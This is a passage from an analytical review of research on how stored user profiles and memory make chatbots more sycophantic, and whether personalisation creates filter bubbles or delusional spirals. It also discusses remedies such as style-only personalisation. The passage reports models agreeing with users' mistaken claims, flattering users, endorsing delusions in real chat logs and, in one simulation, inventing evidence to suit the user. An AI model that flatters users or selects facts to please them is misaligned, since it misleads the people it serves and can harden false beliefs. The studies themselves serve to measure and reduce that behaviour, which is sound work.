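If q is 0.5, this comes to 50%, the same as for a model that ignores the user. If q is 0.9, it comes to 74%. A profile that gets the user's politics backwards would lead the model to argue mostly for the side the user opposes.

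The measured effect may be too high because the regression doesn't account for people who give high marks to everything. A participant who rated the model's guess generously may have rated its explanation generously too. The researchers tested mirroring only with raw conversations, so they can't say whether a memory profile would strengthen it.

### The user's own profile and a stranger's

Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared the effects of a user's own profile and a stranger's, which PReF's test and PRISM-X did not do. Their test set, SycoDrift, contains 3,298 messages, each written for one of 953 invented personas. Each message makes a claim whose validity they had labelled beforehand. They ran 14 models on the messages with different material in the context and counted how often the models agreed when they should not have.

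| Context before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| The persona's own profile, one paragraph long | +6.97 points |
| Another persona's profile | little change |
| A long conversation with a persona, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| A long series of science, maths and coding questions | −1.45 |
| Own profile, then the science, maths and coding questions | +2.42 |
| Own profile, then the persona's own conversation | +3.53 |

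The long conversations ran to 32,000 tokens, or word fragments. The first two rows show that the content of the profile matters, since a stranger's profile has much the same form but had almost no effect. The profile had less effect when it was further from the message. Compared with the same long context without a profile, it added 3.87 points when the technical questions came between it and the message, and 1.82 when the persona's own conversation did. The persona's conversation probably contained much of what was in the profile.

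The wording of the message made a bigger difference than the profile. Without any added context, the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages that suggested the user didn't want to hear disagreement, compared with 14% of messages that welcomed disagreement.

Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. That range exaggerates how differently the models respond to a profile, because some of them almost never agreed inappropriately without one. If a profile multiplied the odds of agreement by 2.4, a model that started at 40% would rise to about 62%, and one that started at 0.2% to about 0.5%. A profile may therefore change two models' odds by the same factor even though one remains much safer to use.

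Every SycoDrift message suits its persona, so the profile is always relevant to the claim. The memories that real assistants store are patchier, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the experiment as a stress test rather than an estimate of how often deployed assistants behave this way.

### What a memory system leaves out

Real memory systems also have to decide what to write down. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested three commercial ones: Mem0, MemOS and Zep. All three condense conversations into short notes. The researchers, who work at the AI company Writer, generated conversations in which a user expresses a misconception and an assistant replies. They then asked the model a multiple-choice question on which that misconception leads to a wrong answer. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without any context switched to the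 user's wrong option. These are the results for GPT-5.2:

| Context | Science and medicine | Moral judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The effect on science questions is small in absolute terms. The moral questions had only two options, and the researchers took them from a collection in which people strongly agree on the right answer. A model may still have used a note about the user's moral outlook to decide whose values to apply, which would help explain the much larger effect on moral questions.

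Bensal and colleagues blame most of the increase on the notes, which tend to keep the user's claim and drop the assistant's correction. Mem0's rate on moral questions was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the misconception (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%). Zep's notes retained more of the assistant's side, and criticism lowered its rate from 24.8% to 15.7%. If the user conceded the point, Mem0's rate fell to 6.9%. The researchers also relabelled the assistant's messages so that Mem0 would take notes on them too, which halved its rate.

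The way a system presents its notes also contributes. When the model saw the full conversation with a minimal prompt, it switched its answer on 12.6% of moral questions. Replacing the conversation with notes raised the rate to 27.7%. Keeping the conversation but presenting it as stored memories raised the rate to 21.4%.

Notes can also help, because users are often right. When the user was right and the assistant supportive, the model corrected its answers to 87% of the moral questions it had first got wrong if it had Mem0's notes, compared with 72% if it had the full conversation. When the user was wrong and the assistant equally supportive, the notes misled the model 44% of the time, compared with 16% for the full conversation. The notes made the model follow the user more in both cases, but the increase was larger when the user was wrong. The figures for correct users are rough, because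 models got few of these questions wrong at first.

The most quoted result is a 25-fold increase for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 1.6% with the full conversation to 40.2% with Mem0. Zep objects in a blog post that this figure comes from only one system, and that the experiment replaced the live conversation with memories, a setup no vendor documents. Zep has a commercial interest, but its first point is correct. The second matters less when a user starts a new chat weeks later, because the assistant may then have only its stored memories.

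Other memory tests had similar results. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with and without memory on 1,700 items built from long simulated conversations. Memory lowered the overall scores by 26% to 61%, but those scores also cover repetitive answers and irrelevant personal references. Only 400 items concern sycophancy, and in 100 of those the user's message contains a factual error connected with their interests. GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting the error, out of 100, was 81 without memory and between 38 and 44 with the four memory methods. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 89 to between 56 and 62. The message contained the error in both conditions, so the stored information made the models less likely to contradict it.

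Hu and colleagues measured the models' attention, which is the weight a model gives to earlier parts of its context as it writes. Each token of retrieved memory received more than twice as much attention as each token of the user's question. The result fits their explanation that memory crowds out the question, though attention alone doesn't prove it.

In *The Price of Agreement*, another study from Writer, Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026) wrote user profiles whose preferences contradicted the correct answers to questions about company accounts. On one test, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 87% to 49% with such a profile in the prompt, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 83% to 24%. Unrelated context had little effect. GPT-5.2 also kept its answer when the user simply said it was wrong or proposed a different one.

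Claude Opus 4.5 showed the opposite weakness on a second test, where it had to find the figures itself. Its accuracy stayed at about 65% with the profile but dropped to 44% when the user proposed a wrong answer. Users would often not have noticed a profile's influence, since the eight models acknowledged it in only 23% to 49% of their answers on the first test. These profiles are a worst case, because Zhao and colleagues wrote each one to mislead.

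### Advisers and debating partners

Kelley and Riedl (2026) argue in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* that the effect of a profile depends on the model's role. They created 500 fictional users by randomly combining ages, occupations, personality traits and similar details. Nine models answered the same prompts with and without one of these user descriptions. GPT-4o-mini then compared each pair of answers, so a result of 50% means the description made no difference.

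| The personalised answer was... | Personal advice | Moral judgement |
|---|---|---|
| more emotionally validating | 65.8% | 63.8% |
| more hedged | 70.0% | 68.3% |
| more accepting of the user's framing | 26.8% | 50.9% |
| more inclined to blame the user | – | 50.3% |

When given a description of the user, the models became gentler in both advice and moral judgements. They also more often challenged the user's framing of the problem when giving advice, and their moral judgements blamed the user just as much as before.

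The result for advice is encouraging, but an answer that challenges the user's framing doesn't necessarily correct it. The judge's instructions also counted answers as challenges if they suggested that the user was focused on the wrong issue. The misplaced advice about nerves that the mother in the earlier example got before her job interview could well count. Kelley and Riedl had cut each advice question to a single sentence without any background, so a personality description gave the models an obvious way to redirect it.

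In debates, the models defended a position and the user said they strongly agreed or disagreed with it. The personalised reply was more open and less confident in 70% of pairs. A paragraph about Washington DC in place of the user description had no such effect, so extra text alone was not the cause. Models were also more likely to soften their replies for users whose descriptions suggested they wanted validation.

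A model can soften its reply without changing its position, so Kelley and Riedl tested whether models switched sides by having two copies of one model, Qwen3 235B, argue for ten rounds. Giving the defender a description of its opponent did not significantly change how often it switched, and if anything it switched less. When the opponent also filled its arguments with personal experience, such as how the issue had affected its family, the odds of switching rose by a factor of about 2.4. In a similar test, a simulated user with a long-term goal kept asking for an easier way out. Personal appeals again weakened the model's resistance, but the description alone did not. The evidence that models playing a peer give up their position therefore comes from what the opponent said during the debate, not from a stored profile.

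Kelley and Riedl also gave the models multiple-choice questions on law and philosophy, with a user who insisted on a wrong answer. Adding a description of the user did not make the models agree with the wrong answer more often.

### Why the results differ

The sharpest conflict concerns moral judgement. Both *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* and Kelley and Riedl used posts from the same forum, all by people whom readers had judged to be at fault. Memory profiles made some models in the first study far less likely to find any fault with the user, while the descriptions in the second left the blame unchanged. Three differences in design could explain this:

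- The memory profiles came from the participants' real conversations and included an instruction to personalise. Kelley and Riedl used random descriptions and gave no instruction.
- The first study limited answers to 75 words, which leaves little room for both sympathy and criticism. Kelley and Riedl asked for about 250.
- The first study counted answers that found no fault at all. Kelley and Riedl asked which of two answers assigned more blame, so two answers that both blamed the user mildly would have come out about even.

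The profile's relevance to the question probably explains much of the remaining disagreement. A random description of someone's age and personality contains no opinion on a law question, so nothing in it favours a wrong answer. The profiles in SycoDrift and the financial tests relate directly to the claim or the answer, and the notes in Writer's memory tests often record the misconception itself. Profiles change a model's tone more easily than its answers, and even a bare list of demographic facts made Qwen3 235B more deferential in debates.

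The choice of model matters too, but a good result on one test doesn't carry over to another. GPT 5.1 showed no significant increase with real users' profiles, yet its close successor GPT-5.2 did badly with misleading financial profiles and with Mem0's notes on moral questions. Claude 4.6 Opus barely changed on SycoDrift, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the same generation, had the 25-fold increase with Mem0. To find out whether their assistant has this problem, developers would have to test it with their own memory system and their own instructions for using it. None of these experiments tested ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude with the memory features the public uses, because the companies don't offer those features through the interfaces that researchers use.

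## Whether personalised models create filter bubbles

A stored profile can make a model agree with its user more often than it should. The further worry about filter bubbles is that months of answers fitted to one person will narrow what that person hears about and harden what they already believe.

### Filter bubbles, echo chambers and polarisation

Eli Pariser, an American internet activist, popularised the term "filter bubble" in his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*, about search engines and news feeds that learn from people's clicks and choose what each person sees. A filter bubble is the narrowed range of information and opinion that results. People may never have asked for this filtering and can't easily tell what is missing.

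An echo chamber depends on people rather than on an algorithm. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020), describes it as a group whose members have learned to distrust outsiders. They may hear opposing arguments every day but dismiss them because of who is making them. People in what Nguyen calls an epistemic bubble don't hear the opposing arguments, and may well change their minds once they do. A filter bubble is an epistemic bubble that a selection system creates.

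Sycophancy is a fault in a single answer, such as assuring the user who supports a higher minimum wage that a rise never causes job losses. A filter bubble is visible only across many answers. Fifty answers to this user could all be accurate but discuss only the pay of cleaners, without mentioning a café that cut its opening hours. A model can also be sycophantic without creating a bubble, if it flatters the user and then sets out the opposing evidence in full.

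Polarisation is a change in opinion in which two groups move further apart, or one person moves further in the direction they already leaned. A filter bubble might cause this, but so might an election campaign, and someone could be in a bubble for years without changing their opinions.

### When the system writes the answer

The systems Pariser described chose among existing articles, whereas a chatbot writes a new text for each request. People reading a list of search results can see that there are more further down, and they can learn from the headline of an article they skip that somebody disagrees. A chatbot's written answer doesn't come with a list of alternatives. Its order and wording can also slant it even if it omits nothing. For example, an answer about the minimum wage might mention job losses in its last sentence, after the words "some economists claim". A researcher who counted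 the sources on each side would call that answer balanced.

An answer generated for one user is also an answer nobody else has read. *Filter Babel* (Sarkar, 2026) imagines a woman called Maya whose news, novels and television are all generated for her alone. When a colleague mentions a documentary about a disaster on Everest, Maya has seen one too, but she doesn't know whether it was the same film. Sarkar worries that people with no shared experience lose the common reference points they need to contest a claim. This is a thought experiment without data, and Sarkar also gives a counterargument, that a system that knows a person's blind spots could present conflicting evidence where that person needs it.

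A chatbot's written answers could even widen what people read, because people do some of the filtering themselves when they search. In *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024), people who researched a political question on an ordinary search page opened an average of 4.48 articles on their own side and 3.28 on the other. If a chatbot summarises everything it retrieves, readers no longer choose which articles to open.

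### The argument in five premises

For a model to build a filter bubble out of somebody's ratings, five things have to be true:

1. Users reward answers that agree with them.
2. A few ratings reveal a person's viewpoint as well as their taste in style.
3. The model fitted to those ratings presents fewer opposing considerations.
4. Seeing fewer of them narrows or hardens what the person believes.
5. The changed beliefs affect the person's next ratings, which train the model further.

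Without the fifth premise, the model would have a fixed slant but there would be no spiral. Without the fourth, people would get poorer answers and keep the opinions they had. The evidence is of very different kinds:

| Premise | Kind of evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Users reward agreement | Experiments and ratings by real people | Averages, with little about individuals |
| Ratings reveal a viewpoint | Analogy with conversations and written profiles | These contain far more than ten ratings |
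| Fewer opposing considerations | Mostly simulated users, plus an analogy with search | No reward fitted to the user |
| Beliefs narrow or harden | Experiments with people, used by analogy | They tested feeds, slanted search and flattery |
| Changed beliefs close the loop | Mathematical models, simulation and chat logs | No real ratings in the loop |

### Whether ratings carry a political signal

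Existing comparisons show a mild average preference for agreeable answers. The search experiment adds a little evidence from thumbs ratings on political answers. The 75 people who used its neutral chatbot each gave an average of 0.29 thumbs-up and 0.08 thumbs-down to answers supporting their view, and 0.21 and 0.04 to answers opposing it. About 78% of the ratings on supportive answers were positive, compared with 84% on opposing ones.

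There were fewer than 50 ratings, too few to establish anything, but they give no sign that people rated answers lower for disagreeing with them. A system that counted only thumbs-up would still infer that people preferred supportive answers, because those received more thumbs-up and more thumbs-down.

The second premise is probably the weakest of the five if taken literally. Models can sometimes infer people's politics from two weeks of conversation, but ten ratings on recipes and spreadsheets would reveal little about anyone's view of rent control. However, a system may not need ratings or a profile to learn a user's opinion, because the user's question can reveal it. One of Sharma, Liao and Xiao's participants, told to research student debt, asked whether the real problem wasn't greedy, overpriced colleges.

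### Whether people see fewer opposing considerations

Sharma, Liao and Xiao asked 115 Americans to research a contested subject, such as universal health care, and write a short essay on it. Some used a search page and others a chatbot built on GPT-4. Both systems drew on the same 47 documents, 18 in favour, 20 against and 9 neutral. In a second experiment, 148 other people used a chatbot slanted towards or against the view they had stated beforehand. The slanted versions could retrieve only neutral documents and documents on one side, and were told to answer with that bias.

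In the table, one-sidedness is the percentage of questions (or sentences) on the user's own side minus the percentage on the other side. At the end, people read two new articles, one on each side, and the last row compares how much they agreed with each.

| | Search page | Neutral chatbot | Chatbot on the user's side | Chatbot on the other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sidedness of questions | 1% | 16% | 43% | 12% |
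| One-sidedness of the essay | 35% | 35% | 52% | 16% |
| Shift towards the user's original side (six-point scale) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Extra agreement with the article on the user's side (five-point scale) | 0.80 | 1.84 | 2.44 | 1.51 |

People asked a larger share of one-sided questions with even the neutral chatbot than with the search page. They typed keywords into the search page but wrote to the chatbot in sentences, which leave more room for an opinion. The difference of 14 percentage points amounts to only about half a question per person, because each person asked about three and a half questions.

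It didn't affect their essays or their stated opinions. But the chatbot's users favoured the article on their own side by about a point more than the search page's users did. This may be because the search page's users had just been reading whole articles from both sides, and so were more willing to consider an opposing one fairly.

The chatbot that took the user's side had a stronger effect. On average, people asked it roughly one more supportive question than they asked the neutral version, so part of a feedback loop appeared within a single conversation. They also didn't notice the slant. Their ratings of its bias did not differ significantly from those of the neutral version, although people did notice when a chatbot leaned against their view. Designers probably can't rely on users to complain about a filter bubble.

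The shift in opinion is less certain. Compared with the neutral chatbot, it was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053). The people in the neutral group also came from the earlier experiment, so only the comparison between the two slanted versions is properly randomised.

This experiment doesn't show whether a model fitted to someone's ratings would lean towards their views, because the researchers built the slant in by hand. Evidence on that question comes from the tests of stored profiles, most of which used invented users. Some profiles led models to endorse mistaken claims, while others mainly softened the models' tone.

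Chat can also narrow a search even without a user profile or political content. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, Allu and Kagan (2026) asked 362 people in New York and New Jersey to pick the event they would most like to attend from several thousand Ticketmaster listings. Participants had a chance to win real tickets. The catalogue had three segments: music, sports, and arts and theatre.

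| | Chat only | Filters only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segments searched | 1.10 | 1.87 | 1.62 |
| Searches for things not in the catalogue | 1.17 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Chose one of the first ten events shown | 63% | 49% | 53% |
| Average value placed on the chosen event | $24.97 | $27.93 | $30.44 |

Allu and Kagan call this an echo chamber, though it involves no group and no distrust. Without a menu, people ask for what they already have in mind and get results that match it. Among people who started with no particular event in mind, chat users valued their choice about $16 less than filter users did. People looking for a specific event did about equally well with chat or filters.

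The experiment is only an analogy for filter bubbles, since the system knew nothing about its users. But the same thing could happen to someone who asks a chatbot about rent control and doesn't ask about its effect on new building because they have never thought about it. The experiment also shows why researchers testing personalisation need to compare a personalised chatbot with one that has no profile. If they compared it with an ordinary search page, they might blame the profile for a narrowing that chat causes by itself.

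### Whether beliefs change

News feeds and video sites have selected content for individuals for years, so researchers have been able to run large trials. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle, Thorson and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment run with Facebook during the 2020 US election. The researchers cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users, who then saw more content from the other side and less uncivil language. The researchers had planned to measure eight attitudes, including ideological extremity and belief in false claims, and they detected no change in any of them.

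In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu, Savas and colleagues (2025) built a video site resembling YouTube and slanted its recommendations. Across four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, the slant had little effect on participants' policy views.

Showing people opposing political views hasn't reliably helped either. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) cites two field experiments on Twitter. In one, researchers replaced people's feeds with ones that leaned the opposite way. Engagement rose, but people did not report understanding the other side any better. In the other, recommending accounts with opposing views made people less willing to talk to someone from the other side.

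The literature is hard to summarise. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) lists studies that found echo chambers in recommender systems and studies that didn't, and one paper by Hosseinmardi and colleagues appears in both lists.

These trials count against a strong version of the fourth premise, but they don't refute it. Changing a feed for a few months may not change adults with settled opinions, and leaving a bubble late is different from never having been in one. A feed is also only part of what a person reads. A chatbot could have more influence because it answers directly, in a friendly voice, and people consult it about their own decisions.

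#### Flattering advice

The evidence of harm is better when the subject is the user's own behaviour. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This is a relative increase, so if people approved of 40 actions in a hundred, the models would approve of about 60.

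The Decoder, a technology news site, describes one of the cases, in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was wrong. The most popular reply on Reddit said that when there are no bins, you should take your rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

In three randomised experiments with 2,405 people, Cheng and colleagues found that even one conversation with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. This suggests that agreement can make people surer that they are right. But the researchers tested flattery in general, which a model can offer without knowing anything about the user, and a judgement about one quarrel is probably easier to shift than a long-held political belief.

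#### Five days with a personalised adviser

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested personalisation itself in *Tailored to you*. The 992 people who completed the trial talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received no information about them, another's received summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third's received a description based on a long questionnaire.

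Participants rated both personalised versions as much more personal, but personalisation had little effect on most outcomes. People in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot each day and judged it more competent and useful, and these ratings rose by about the same amount with or without a profile. Personalisation did not lead people to accept more impossible suggestions in a task at the end.

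Some of the differences that did appear were the opposite of what people usually fear. On the first day, people with personalised models were less inclined to take the advice. The version with memory had no memories yet, only an instruction to personalise, so the instruction alone may have put people off. After five days, both personalised groups were also less likely than the control group to say that it is acceptable to seek advice from chatbots. In the final task, however, people who had used the version with memory accepted more of the chatbot's plausible suggestions. This finding was exploratory and had no correction for the number of tests.

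Akbulut and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure explained more than personalisation did. This is a reasonable reading, but every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't separate the effect of using a chatbot from the effect of answering the same questionnaire five days in a row. They designed the trial to detect differences of 0.3 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed smaller ones. After the model sometimes escalated the emotional content in a pilot, they instructed it not to. This instruction may have removed one way the model could harden a user's view of a quarrel.

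The largest gap in the evidence about filter bubbles is that nobody measured political or factual beliefs. The profiles were also given as text in the prompt, and Akbulut and colleagues say that a model trained with a personal reward might behave quite differently.

#### Tailoring that works against a belief

A model can use what it knows about a person to challenge them. In one experiment, reported in *Just the Facts* (2026), people who held a conspiracy belief explained why they believed it. Some then had a three-round conversation with GPT-5.2 about the belief, others read a single message tailored to their reasons, and a control group talked to the model about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. The paper's subtitle, "How Dialogues with AI Reduce Conspiracy Beliefs", indicates that the conversations reduced belief.

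The effect of giving a model personal information therefore depends on whether training rewards the model for pleasing the person or for getting the facts right.

Tailoring may not make models much more persuasive. According to Akbulut and colleagues, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tailored political arguments to people's demographics or initial attitudes, using prompts, fine-tuning and personalised reward models. This made only a small difference to persuasion compared with the model's size or training method.

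### Whether the loop closes

How serious the last premise is depends on how far each round of answers moves the user. A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows this. Suppose a user picks the agreeing answer 60% of the time, which gives a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. Training at β = 0.5, from a model that agrees half the time, doubles the gap to 0.81, so the model agrees 69% of the time. Now suppose that using this model adds a fraction s of its log-odds to the user's own before the next set of ratings. If L is the log-odds that the user picks agreement, then

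$$L_{t+1}=0.41+\frac{s}{\beta}\,L_t.$$

When s/β is below one, L settles at 0.41/(1 − s/β). With s = 0.1, the model ends up agreeing 73% of the time instead of 69%, which nobody would notice. With s = 0.4 it ends up at 98%. With s = 0.6 there is no limit, and the user eventually rejects every answer that disagrees. (This assumes that each round of training starts from the original model and uses only the latest ratings.)

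So a feedback loop can exist without being harmful. The weak effects found in trials of feeds suggest that s is small, but none of those trials measured s for a chatbot.

#### A rational user who spirals

Some people have come to hold delusional beliefs after long conversations with chatbots. In early 2025 an accountant named Eugene Torres, who had no history of mental illness, became convinced within weeks that he was trapped in a false universe. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, asked whether this could happen to someone who reasons perfectly. In their model, a user starts out undecided about a claim that is in fact true. Each round has four steps:

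1. The user states an opinion, picked at random in proportion to her current belief.
2. The chatbot sees two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of pointing the wrong way.
3. With probability π, the chatbot reports whatever best supports the opinion she stated, and invents it if necessary. Otherwise it reports one of the two pieces at random.
4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

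Each report multiplies or divides her odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If the reports for the falsehood outnumber those for the truth by twelve, she is more than 99% sure of the falsehood, since 1.5¹² is about 130. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic spiral if it happens within 100 rounds. They ran 10,000 simulated conversations for each value of π. Spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot but happened half the time with one that always flattered, because the user's own early opinions decided whether she moved towards the truth or the falsehood.

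Forbidding the chatbot to invent things reduced the spirals but did not end them. When the user states the false opinion, an impartial chatbot supports it 40% of the time. A truthful flatterer can support it whenever at least one of the two pieces of evidence points the wrong way, and the chance of that is

$$1-0.6^2=64\%.$$

On this arithmetic, a user who has come to believe the falsehood will then see more support for it than challenges to it, as long as the chatbot flatters in more than about 42% of its replies. The chatbot never lies, but it creates a small filter bubble by selecting accurate facts to suit the user.

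Warning the user that the chatbot may be sycophantic also helped, but did not solve the problem. In this version, she estimates how often it is sycophantic as she goes along. Spirals became much rarer, but they were still more common than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher values, the flattery became easy to spot. Sycophancy was harder for her to detect when the chatbot selected truths than when it invented things. This somewhat resembles real cases such as that of Torres, who came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him but continued to spiral.

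The result depends on strong assumptions. The user has no other source of information and treats every report as new evidence, for up to 100 rounds. Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist being misled, but someone who gives little weight to what chatbots say, or who asks a friend, would be harder to mislead. The rate of flattery is also fixed in advance. The model covers how answers change beliefs and how beliefs change the next message, but it doesn't include ratings or training, and so leaves out how the chatbot learned to flatter.

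In real conversations, chatbots and users show some influence on each other. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) examined chat logs from people with delusional beliefs, many of whom thought the chatbot was sentient. The chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6% of their messages, and the users in 15.3% of theirs. A statistical model with influence in both directions fitted the logs significantly better than one that left out the chatbot's influence on the user.

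That is what a loop would look like, but the data are observational and come from people chosen because they had delusions. We can't use them to estimate how often ordinary users enter such a loop, and a better fit is weaker evidence of cause than an experimental result would be.

#### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu and colleagues modelled a feedback loop that runs through training. One language model and N − 1 users estimate the same unknown quantity, each from their own noisy measurements. The language model also learns from the users' beliefs, with weight λ₁, and each user learns from the model's, with weight λ₂. A weight of 1 means the other side's beliefs count as much as one's own. Users wrongly treat the model's estimate as independent, although it already contains their own opinions. They therefore count their own evidence twice, become overconfident, and pass that confidence back to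 the model.

Qiu and colleagues proved that everyone settles permanently on a false value when

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2>1$$

and that everyone finds the truth otherwise. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough.

They add that fitting a model to each person would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. But their formula implies that a small one is harder to lock. With a single user, N − 1 is 1, so λ₁λ₂ has to exceed one. The user or the model must therefore give the other's beliefs more weight than their own evidence. Heavy personalisation could still cause this. If a model gave its user's beliefs twice the weight of its own evidence, the chamber would lock once the user gave the model's beliefs a little over half the weight of their own evidence.

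In a simulation of the idea, 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, held opinions on each of four topics from a Reddit debating forum. They repeatedly consulted an "authority", which was the same model with access to everyone's opinions. On every topic, the whole group converged close to either 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the copies were told how far to trust the authority, and language models are poor stand-ins for individual people. The outcome is also close to the opposite of a filter bubble, because everyone came to hold the same view.

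Qiu and colleagues then looked for signs of lock-in in WildChat, a public collection of chat logs. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages, and whether its trend changed when a new version of GPT replaced an old one. On their main measure, variety took a downward turn at all three dates they could test. But over the whole year it fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. When they followed heavy users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

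They call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. People may use a new version for different tasks. A narrower set of topics also doesn't mean a narrower set of beliefs. These models were trained for everyone, so the result isn't direct evidence about personal profiles.

### Whether anyone has followed the whole loop

None of these studies followed real people around the whole loop with a reward fitted to each user. That doesn't prove that no such study exists, but the closest ones each leave out something essential:

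- PRISM-X fitted a model to each participant's own ratings and let them try it. It measured which model they preferred, not what they believed, and it did not retrain the model afterwards.
- Williams and colleagues did retrain a model over several rounds of feedback, but the users were simulated and shared one model.
- Google DeepMind's trial followed real people for five days, with profiles made of text and no training on their ratings.
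- Hackenburg and colleagues used personalised reward models and measured political opinions. Their aim was to persuade people, whereas a model trained on a user's ratings learns to please them.

The feedback loop needs new ratings, and their scarcity would make the full experiment hard to run. It also weakens the argument that personalised models create filter bubbles. If users rated as rarely as Google's developers rated their coding assistant, a profile that needed ten new ratings for each update would be updated about three times in a decade. A system that learned from everything its users typed would update much faster.

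## Ways to personalise without reinforcing what users already believe

The most direct remedy is to let a user's ratings change how the model writes but not what it claims. A system like PReF would learn each user's weights for length, formality and format, but keep the weights on agreement and accuracy the same for everyone.

### Letting ratings change only the style

For the user who picked the agreeing answer eight times in ten, training on an agreement weight of 1.39 at β = 0.5 produced a model that agreed 94% of the time. If the designer sets the weight to zero, training leaves the odds of agreement unchanged, and the model agrees half the time, as it did before training. The model still adapts to the user's preferences about length or format.

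Agreeing with a mistaken user half the time is still a poor result, so the reward also needs an accuracy score from a source other than the user. With the earlier accuracy weight of 1.50 and β = 1, setting the agreement weight to zero reduces how often the trained model agrees with a mistaken user from 26% to 18%.

This works only if the system can tell agreement apart from everything else. Suppose that in all ten of the user's comparisons the agreeing answer was also one unit warmer. The ratings then can't show which quality the user liked, and a regression with a small penalty splits the credit evenly, giving each a weight of about 0.69. If agreeing answers go on being warmer, rewarding warmth also rewards agreement:

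| What the designer does | Weight on agreement | Weight on warmth | Model agrees (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the learned agreement weight | 1.39 | 0 | 94% |
| Sets it to zero, with warmth unrelated to agreement | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Fits both weights, then sets agreement to zero | 0 | 0.69 | 80% |
| Leaves agreement out and fits warmth alone | 0 | 1.39 | 94% |

In the last row the profile contains nothing about agreement, and an inspector would see only that the user likes warm answers.

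Some evidence suggests that real training has this problem. For example, the supportiveness rubric increased inappropriate agreement even though it didn't mention sycophancy. Of the 50 values that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found most likely to make a language-model judge favour sycophantic answers, 86% involved emotional validation and 52% involved matching the user's opinions. They also cite a 2026 *Nature* paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, which found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

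Gârbacea proposes a general version of the restriction. Style, tone, length, format and level of expertise can vary with the user, while factual accuracy and safety-critical information stay the same for everyone. Value-laden and emotionally charged topics need safeguards, such as telling users what the system has inferred about them. This is a sensible starting point, but tone can convey agreement without users noticing. Gârbacea also treats emphasis as safe to personalise, although emphasis alone can slant an answer. Gârbacea reports no experiment testing the proposal.

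### Reward components that people can read

Before designers can switch off the part of a reward model that rewards agreement with the user, they have to find it. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) tries to make the parts of a reward model easier to interpret. Its model has several small scoring functions, called experts, and a router that reads the prompt and sets how much each expert's score counts. With the usual training, the router spreads its weight almost evenly and the experts end up nearly identical. The researchers added three terms to the training objective. The first pushes the router to rely on few experts for each prompt, the second makes it use all the experts across the dataset, and the third penalises experts whose scores rise and fall together.

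The experts were trained on Reddit posts from four areas (academic, professional, cooking and fiction) without area labels. Among the 50 posts that gave each expert the most weight, 84.8% came from the expert's main area with the new objective, compared with 60.8% with ordinary training. The new objective lowered overall accuracy from 72.9% to 70.2%, and by about one point on a larger, more varied dataset.

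The experts were also easier to recombine for a new preference. The researchers froze them and adjusted only the router, using 50 comparisons for each of seven preferences, such as humour or scientific rigour. Accuracy rose by 25.8 points to 72.1%, while the same procedure with ordinary experts gained 9.6 points and reached 53.5%. With just five comparisons, the new method gained 14 points. But ordinary experts did better for users who wanted factual accuracy (89.2% against 83.6%), and the new method reached only 55.1% for those who wanted friendliness.

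This makes the model more readable, but it doesn't yet isolate a weight for agreement that a designer could set to zero. The router sees the prompt but not the answer, so the experts mostly correspond to kinds of request, such as competition mathematics or summaries. Agreement is a property of the answer and could be present in every expert. The labels are also imprecise, with a correlation of 0.38 on the larger dataset between an expert's description and the prompts the router sent to it. Wang, Mu and colleagues warn that models which adapt this easily could overfit to a person's preferences and bypass safety constraints.

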